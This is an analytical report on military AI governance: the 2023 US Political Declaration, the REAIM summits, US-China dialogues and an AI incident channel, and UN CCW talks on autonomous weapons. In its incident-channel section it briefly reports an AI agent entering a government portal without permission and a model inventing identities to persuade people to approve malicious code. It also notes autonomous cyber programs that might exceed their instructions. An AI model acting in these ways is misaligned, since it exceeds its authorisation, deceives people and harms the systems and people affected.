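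The final text contains ten measures. States should use steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI lawful, and have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. They should reduce unintended bias and take "appropriate care". Their own defence staff should be able to audit how developers built a system. People who use a system or approve its use need enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine without thinking. Each system should have a well-defined purpose, be rigorously tested for that purpose throughout its life, and have safeguards such as a way to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. The endorsing states also promise to carry out the measures, publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, and keep meeting.

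In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary co-written by one of the declaration's drafters, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the declaration creates no new legal obligations and covers everything from weapons to payroll software. They explain that states promise only to reduce unintended bias, because nobody can eliminate bias and because an army may deliberately build a preference for air defence officers into a program that screens people for promotion. The provision on audits gives no access to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment, so rivals learn nothing from it.

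The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks defend this wording, arguing that testing and safeguards should grow stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. That is reasonable, because a payroll program does not need the same tests as a missile. But the drafters could have written stricter rules just for weapons. By covering every military use of AI, they made it very hard to show that a state had broken its commitments.

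Endorsements came quickly at first. Steene and Jenks reported 32 on 1 November 2023, and Vergun reported 47 two weeks later in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The number reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by March 2025. China, Russia and India never joined.

In March 2024, more than 150 officials from 46 endorsing states and 14 observers met outside Washington for two days to discuss how to apply the declaration, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). They formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the one on assurance, which dealt with testing, well-defined uses and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led work on training and documentation, and Austria led work on legal review, senior oversight and bias. The Pentagon also showed the visitors its online Responsible AI Toolkit,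 a set of guides for officials who run AI projects, and said allies liked how much of it was public.

The groups were to report to a second full meeting in 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that the process stopped when the Trump administration took office that year. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn its endorsement. Its submission on *Resolution 79/239*, sent to the UN after the change of government, still counted the 58 endorsers and praised the ten measures. The declaration still formally exists, but the United States no longer convenes the meetings where the practical work was supposed to happen.

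### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits are open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, whereas the American process was for governments only.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by March 2025 | Yes | No | No |
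| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No | No |

The Hague document committed its signatories to little more than developing and using military AI in line with their existing legal obligations and without undermining international security, as IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* describes. That may be why both the United States and China could accept it.

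The Seoul Blueprint was longer, with 20 actions. States undertook to keep AI from helping terrorists and others obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to maintain human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reported that about 30 governments that had sent representatives did not back it. According to Just Security, China's main objection was to the nuclear passage. China's foreign ministry did not give that reason. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), listed China's own principles and said that other delegations had received them well. Two months later, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on much the same nuclear principle, so Beijing's difficulty was probably with accepting it in that document and alongside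 those states.

Between the second and third summits a Global Commission, set up by the Dutch government for two years, worked out what the declarations should mean in practice. Its report of September 2025, *Responsible by Design*, has five core recommendations:

- base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law;
- adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life;
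- conclude a legally binding agreement that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- set up a permanent forum for dialogue;
- create a central network of experts to help states that lack knowledge and resources.

The third summit met on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of several months. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the summit's document includes only the first two of these recommendations. Those two were the easiest, since most governments already said that they accepted them. The commentary slightly understates progress on the expert network, because the states did agree to promote regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. The document omits the nuclear recommendation and covers nuclear issues in less depth than the Seoul Blueprint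 did.

In most respects, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) is the most detailed of the three summit documents. It recommends that operators complete structured training before using a system in operations. Under its recommendations, militaries should write testing requirements into their procurement rules and limit each system to the uses they have tested it for. They should also keep audit trails, have a way to report incidents, and appoint someone such as a chief responsible AI officer. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should depend on factors including the operator's training and fatigue. The document also suggests that states might visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for crisis communication.

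These recommendations are worded more weakly than the measures in the American declaration, which the endorsing states say they "will" implement. At A Coruña they "invite" states, companies and others to act, and several of the recommendations begin with "consider" or "encourage". A government could endorse the document and follow none of the recommendations without breaking a promise.

Even so, fewer states signed. Of the 85 that attended, 35 had endorsed the text by the end of the summit, and ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026) lists them. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The undated official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, and the later signatories include Japan, Australia and Kenya. Costa Rica is on the newspaper's list but not the official one. Three signatories, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear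 weapons.

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) gives two explanations for the fall. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates said that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. The list of signatories partly fits the second explanation. Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, did not sign, although most of their European neighbours did.

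### Why Washington and Beijing did not sign

American officials do not seem to have given a public reason for not endorsing the A Coruña text, and the reasons they gave elsewhere explain it badly. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. Its *Explanation of vote* said that Washington would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed talks on the subject outside the UN, where the summits take place. An earlier US submission had complained of "vague new standards", such as "meaningful human control", and asked for concrete measures like testing and training. The A Coruña text does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control" and is largely about testing and training.

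A better explanation is that the administration does not want to join collective statements about restraint, whatever their content. Just Security points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which promises "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allows "any lawful use". American officials also describe their own practice as a "gold standard" for the world, so they have little reason to sign a standard set by others. The administration has still kept some rules at home. Even President Trump, in his memorandum of June 2026, acknowledged the need to maintain oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

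China's delegation did not publicly explain its decision either. Its leader, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control and that states should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He wanted rules to rest on broad consensus, with the UN playing its proper part. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* pairs this statement with an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper that does not speak for the foreign ministry. Jin wrote that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and feared the framework would lock in Western countries' lead while China was still catching up.

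These two objections are hard to reconcile, because a text too vague to mean anything can hardly hold China back. They make more sense together if Beijing is concerned about who writes the first rules, since vague principles drafted by others can later become firm standards. Jin attributes much the same motive to the United States, writing that it does not want to set standards together with countries like China.

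Governments also worry about restraining themselves while their enemies do not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to hold back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The term describes a ban on a useful weapon well, but it fits the A Coruña recommendations less well, because an army that tests its software and trains its operators usually fights better. Testing and training take time, however, and in early 2026 the Pentagon was trying above all to save time.

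### What changed in practice

Rules that armed forces adopted because of these declarations are hard to find. Steene and Jenks trace parts of the 2023 declaration to Pentagon policies that predate it. The declaration's provision on bias closely resembles one of NATO's principles for responsible use, so many of the first endorsers had already accepted much of what they signed. Britain published its directive on dependable military AI a year after endorsing the declaration, but the directive followed from a British policy of 2022.

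Alliance rules may affect what armies buy more than the summits do. Spain's chief of defence, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, said at A Coruña that NATO's principles were "mandatory requirements" for any AI system within the alliance, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026). That probably overstates their force, since the principles are political. Still, NATO members have a practical reason to follow common rules that signatories such as Ghana and Panama lack, because their systems have to work with those of their allies.

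States with no policy of their own have the most to gain from declarations, but there is little evidence about them. Kenya hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025 and endorsed the 2026 text. For the summit, UNIDIR (2026) published a survey of existing national policies, with data on which assurances states look for when they buy different kinds of military AI. Such a survey can show what governments do, but not whether a declaration led them to do it. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for companies that sell AI to armed forces, with help from Microsoft and Hitachi's American arm. These may be useful to companies that sell to several governments and would rather meet one set of expectations.

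The best evidence on training comes from the United States, which wrote the declaration, and it is not encouraging. The United States promised in 2023 to train its personnel against automation bias, but in spring 2026 an American analyst still trusted the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. One failure does not show that the training had no effect elsewhere. However, the Pentagon office responsible for teaching the department's AI principles was still mostly unstaffed in February 2026, so few people can have been teaching them.

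The lack of staff supports the critics' main complaint, that vague words commit countries to nothing. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Seoul document would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. None of the four texts includes a budget, a deadline or a body to collect reports. Governments can write firmer declarations when they want results. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine is also non-binding, but in it the two countries agreed to develop AI-enabled forces together, start with pilot projects and settle further arrangements within a few months. That declaration is meant to speed up military AI, and both governments expect to benefit directly.

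Some critics go further and suspect that voluntary principles serve to prevent a treaty. The American submission supports this suspicion by presenting the declaration as the alternative to new legal prohibitions. But the summits have not noticeably slowed the campaign for a treaty. Austria, a leader of that campaign, endorsed the American declaration, led one of the declaration's working groups and signed the A Coruña text.

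Defenders reply that the declarations were only meant as a start. Steene and Jenks called theirs "still only a first step". Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it was "not just a piece of paper", because the meetings would help states meet the standards. Mallory Stewart of the State Department argued that governments needed a place to discuss their difficulties in private. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended the slow pace in Seoul because going "too fast, too soon" would drive countries away, and the fall in signatures at A Coruña suggests he had a point.

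This reply was strong in 2024, when 60 governments were meeting and dividing up the work, but it is weaker now that the meetings have stopped. Nixon's announcement is the defenders' best precedent because a treaty followed within three years, but his successors kept supporting that treaty. The summits have never depended entirely on Washington, and RSIS thinks middle powers could keep them going. RSIS also recommends that a fourth summit work on carrying out the existing documents instead of producing a new one. The A Coruña meeting ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth summit.

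The signatories could also make their promises easier to check without waiting for the great powers. For example, they could agree to label any intelligence report drafted with AI. Allies exchange such reports, so they would have some chance of noticing a missing label, whereas nobody can check a promise of appropriate care. With a label, the American officers who received the report on the Chinese ship would also have known to go back to the original material before they launched the aircraft.

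## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, but they have reached several understandings about AI with each other. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met again in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this is legally binding, and China has not published the understanding about military decisions.

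### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, and the two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

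Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the one-sentence agreement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and had urged China to follow, but it had not done so before Lima. In July 2024 China had broken off talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

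MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was a mutual declaration, not a bargain. Each country thought the policy wise for its own reasons, so neither's restraint depended on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the commitment should be fairly stable, because neither side gains much by breaking it. It also probably changed little in either country's practice.

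The 2024 statement's commitment to human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces can still let AI interpret radar warnings, pick targets or draft the options that a president sees. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries were showing signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, as cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A leader with ten minutes to decide and only a program's assessment to go on would still meet the commitment, and a leader who switched on an automatic launch system at the start of a crisis could claim to meet it too.

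### How the talks restarted

An announcement that had little to do with armed forces revived the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi discussed AI, and Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

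On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed the incident channel, through which the two countries would alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Four days later China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

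After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | Washington's version | Beijing's version |
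|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
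| Terminology | Both agreed to say "super intelligence" for applicable technologies | Nothing |

The two governments can agree on wording, but they evidently did not settle on a common name for AI. In May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September both governments' lists had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports the White House's claim that Beijing had accepted the term. Chinese officials kept writing "AI". When Trump asked in November for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", Xinhua kept his phrase but used "AI" when reporting what Xi said.

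This does no harm as long as everyone knows that the two words mean the same thing. It might matter if officials had to decide whether an event belonged in the channel. In ordinary English, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, which plainly excludes a small program that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat. The White House's phrase "applicable technologies" does not settle the question.

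### November 2026

The Chinese list also recorded, outside its eight numbered results, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, including Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international office. Some news reports, including UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, called this the first meeting of their working group on crisis communication. It was the first since the September announcement, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The American account, summarised in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions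 "additional channels", but neither it nor the Chinese account mentions AI.

The two militaries held their regular talks on safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officers reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters and set an agenda for 2027. The published account of these talks does not mention uncrewed craft either.

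On 10 November Bessent described Washington's aims for the AI dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. By 5 December neither government seems to have announced a separate session in November. If they count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange, they met their deadline without a meeting of experts. The September session within the trade talks is still the only one clearly on record.

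The channel has not visibly progressed either. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials would settle the channel's details in the following days. They do not appear to have published any details since. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Xi agreed to in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions.

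The military commitment comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish the agreement, leaving the Chinese military freer. Or Bessent may have taken a general remark about human control and applied it to war. Xi would have had little trouble agreeing, because Chinese diplomats already say that weapons must stay under human control, as Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated in Geneva in June. But a declaration works by being public, and only Washington has made this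 one public. Until Beijing does too, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima sentence, which both governments published.

Bessent's words also leave the agreement's scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him, via Reuters, as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, that includes a drone's choice of target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which leaves minor ones to software. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

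A promise that humans will decide whether to launch major operations requires almost no change from either military, since commanders and politicians already make those decisions. It does not restrict what autonomous weapons do once an operation has begun. Even the American move to intercept the Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have complied, because humans ordered it.

### How the incident channel might work

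A channel needs agreed triggers, people to run it and some idea of which events should be handled elsewhere. The day after the White House published its list, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since spoken of "serious incidents", without saying who decides whether an incident is serious.

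Two incidents reported that summer suggest what officials had in mind. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing would need to know quickly that a company's software was responsible, not the US government.

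The channel is less suited to military incidents. The governments have not said whether it covers them, so the table below is inferred from what they have published.

| Event | AI incident channel | Military channels |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent breaks into a government network in the other country | The clearest case | Unlikely |
| A military's automated cyber defence strikes back at a server in the other country | Possible, if the military tells the officials who run the channel | Possible, if officers may discuss secret cyber operations |
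| An uncrewed patrol boat hits the other side's warship | Only if someone already knows that software failed | The natural route, through the defence telephone link |

The automated cyber defence is the most worrying of the three because neither kind of channel was designed for it. The damaged side may see only an attack from a foreign military address. The side whose software struck back may not notice for hours, and to tell its rival it would have to admit that it had been defending, or spying on, a particular network.

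So far, the officials who would run the channel come from the economic side of government. Bessent proposed it, He Lifeng is China's chief trade negotiator, and the commerce ministry announced the first dialogue. According to The Straits Times' article on the experts' proposals, China has formally assigned AI to its foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share responsibility for AI. A warning received by the Treasury would therefore have to reach the Pentagon before a commander could act on it, and Beijing would need a similar handover.

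Placing the channel in the trade talks has advantages. The talks are among the busiest official contacts between the two countries, with eight rounds by September, and the people who run them have the presidents' attention. Treasury and commerce officials may also find it easier than military officers would to discuss a faulty commercial product. But the two governments are quarrelling over trade. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, and that a trade truce expires in January. Beijing has suspended military contacts over political disputes before, so keeping chips off the AI agenda may not protect the channel if the ministry that answers it is also preparing countermeasures.

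### Proposals for something more definite

Days before Xi's visit in September, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by two members of its Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that the United States and China let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command and control or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell that this had happened.

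Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed similar red lines. Under them, AI would never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would also be protected. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as deliberate.

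As The Straits Times describes them, these proposals limit who may start an attack, not what people may order. An American or Chinese commander could still send hackers into the other side's nuclear command system. This makes the red lines easier to accept, and they address accidents but not deliberate attacks. Compliance would be hard to check because the victim of an intrusion can see the code in its network but not whether a person launched it. Like the Lima sentence, the red lines would depend mostly on each side wanting them for its own reasons. Both governments have such a reason, since a program that entered a nuclear command network without orders could draw its owner into a war.

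Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would help. She wrote in January that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Jiang worries about automated exchanges that escalate faster than people can intervene. If Freeman is right, the hotline could carry a warning to Beijing in minutes, but Beijing would answer long after such an exchange was over. The warning would still be useful, because the Americans could explain themselves without waiting for a reply. An accident on the Chinese side would be more dangerous, because officers would need permission before reporting it.

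Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body instead of a telephone line. Their dialogue would have four functions:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- set procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
- meet after an incident to review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, on both the military and the civilian side, and the two governments would introduce the parts in stages. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as the patrol boat in the table. This arrangement would fill most of the gaps in the channel announced in September. The shared definitions would define an incident, and the review meetings would give officials a reason to keep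 talking when nothing was wrong. Regular use tends to keep a channel working, as the risk reduction centers showed. The military subgroup is the weak point, because the defence ministries' published accounts of their November talks do not mention AI, so it is not clear that they want one.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more limited dialogue in which technical experts compare how they test models and reduce risks, with no treaty, trading of concessions or shared norms for now. Red lines might come later, after the exchanges have restored some trust. Two analysts they cite are more ambitious. Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could become a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters including autonomous military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

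MacCarthy and Schonander's caution makes sense for limits on AI models, which each country would see as giving up part of its lead, but it makes less sense for incident reports. Neither side would give up a capability by agreeing on what counts as an accident, and waiting for trust to return would leave the two militaries without a reporting procedure during the years when they are fielding these systems fastest. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves allow for "a commitment to reach out" in urgent cases, which comes close to an incident channel. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals from the Track II dialogue.

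### When both sides say "human control"

Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" addresses a problem with all these understandings, which is that two governments can use the same words and permit very different things.

Suppose an American or Chinese officer on a disputed island sets an air defence battery to fire automatically overnight at anything that flies in fast and low without identifying itself. If human control means that a person approves every shot, the battery is not under human control. If it means that a person can stop the weapon, the battery meets the definition, although an operator with four seconds to react has little chance of stopping it. If it means that a commander has chosen the mission and set its limits, the battery meets the definition all night, even while the officer is asleep.

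American policy leans toward the commander's responsibility. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each target, and Washington has dismissed "meaningful human control" as a vague new standard. Chinese diplomats speak of human control more freely, but China has defined weapons that lack it very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it listed features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that no human intervenes during the entire task and that the weapon cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off would fall outside the definition, so China can build one while calling for weapons to stay under human control.

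The two militaries may therefore allow much the same weapons under different slogans. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, which is also what the Pentagon wants. Without defined limits, Liao said, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on AI recommendations. The phrase would then lose its meaning in both countries, even if neither broke a promise.

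The phrase may also have a political meaning in China. War on the Rocks notes that Beijing judges the risks of AI by how they affect its own security and the Communist Party's, as well as international stability. When Xi says that AI must remain under human control, he may be thinking partly of who controls what chatbots tell Chinese citizens. American officials would be reading too much into the statement if they took it purely as a promise about weapons.

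Misunderstandings of this kind are dangerous mainly after an accident. Suppose a Chinese air-defense battery malfunctioned and shot down an American aircraft. If Washington believed that China had promised human approval of every shot, it would think Beijing was lying when it truthfully said the shootdown was an accident.

A common definition could describe what the person does instead of using the word "control". For example, the two governments could agree that before any weapon fires at the other side's forces in peacetime, someone who has seen the sensor data must approve that shot and be free to refuse. Or they could compare answers to a list of cases, such as the battery at night, and publish the differences. The Track II experts have taken a similar approach to their parallel glossaries, and progress has been slow. According to Brookings, they published the first terms in August 2024,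 added nine in March 2025, and added one more in January 2026.

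## Why is there no binding treaty, and what is the UN doing instead?

In September 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a working definition of an autonomous weapon. In November they gave themselves until 2028 to write an international instrument on such weapons, but they have not agreed that it will be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a binding treaty, and any member can block one because the convention works by consensus.

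Members of the 1980 convention attach protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want another for autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before they attack, including when they use autonomous weapons. The difficulty, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

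### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, above all those whose effects a commander cannot predict or limit, and to regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposes limits on what the regulated weapons may attack, where and for how long, and a reliable way to switch them off, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. Under such rules, a navy could probably send a drone to hunt warship radars over open sea for an hour, but it could not leave one over a city for a week.

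The ICRC goes further in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which asks states to ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. A soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound in the seconds before a strike, making it illegal to attack him. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine software reliably detecting this in realistic combat. It would also confine autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters by the time a drone finds it.

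These weapons are more like anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned, than artillery shells, because both they and mines are triggered by whoever comes along. A defender of these weapons could point out that a shell can't detect surrender either, but a gunner fires a shell at a place and time that somebody chose, and it lands within a minute or so.

### What the experts agreed in September

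Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "a set of elements of an instrument" and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the definition covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

Before the group adopted the text without a vote, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that reading, a loitering munition that needs human approval on one mission and attacks by itself on the next is an autonomous weapon on both. Inspectors would therefore not have to tell the two missions apart, which they could not have done. The definition also covers many weapons already in service, such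 as air defence guns with an automatic mode, so no government with a modern military would accept a ban on everything it covers.

The chair also distinguished between groups and categories of targets. Drones that officers send against a particular tank column seem to fall outside the definition, but drones sent to attack any tank they find fall inside it.

China joined this consensus, although its 2018 paper had defined such weapons much more narrowly. One feature the paper listed was that nobody could stop the weapons once they had started. The agreed definition is a "working characterization" that states may revise, so China may still hold its narrower view.

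The rest of the report says that armed forces need control and human judgement to comply with the law, and that people cannot pass their responsibility to a machine. It also lists ways to reduce bias and other risks. The adopted text omits much of the detail in earlier drafts. The table compares the final report with the drafts of December 2025 and July 2026, using the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), the ICRC's paper and statements governments made afterwards.

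| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate or limit | Ban on using them | No specific ban |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | Nothing |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Nothing |
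| A person must authorise major changes to the mission or targets | Included | Nothing |
| Only objects that are military by nature | In the December draft, gone by July | Nothing |
| Weapons that target people | No ban in the July draft | No ban |

Some of the cuts came in the last two days. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing because of a dispute over one verb, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph.

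In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. France and Spain said the two-part design had survived, but Cuba said it had not. Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no legal duties and would not lead to a treaty.

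### The case for new law and the case against

The ICRC and most of the states that want a treaty think the general rules leave too much open. For example, the law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how long a drone may search before its commander's judgement about the area is out of date. Each military answers such questions for itself, usually in secret. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

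The other governments set out their positions in September at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, where members decide the convention's future roughly every five years. The UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their statements.

The United States holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that armed forces need more guidance on how to apply it. Its delegation praised the September report and asked for several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons, which it called a "confidence building and transparency measure". In early October the United States suggested a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los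 "robots asesinos"*.

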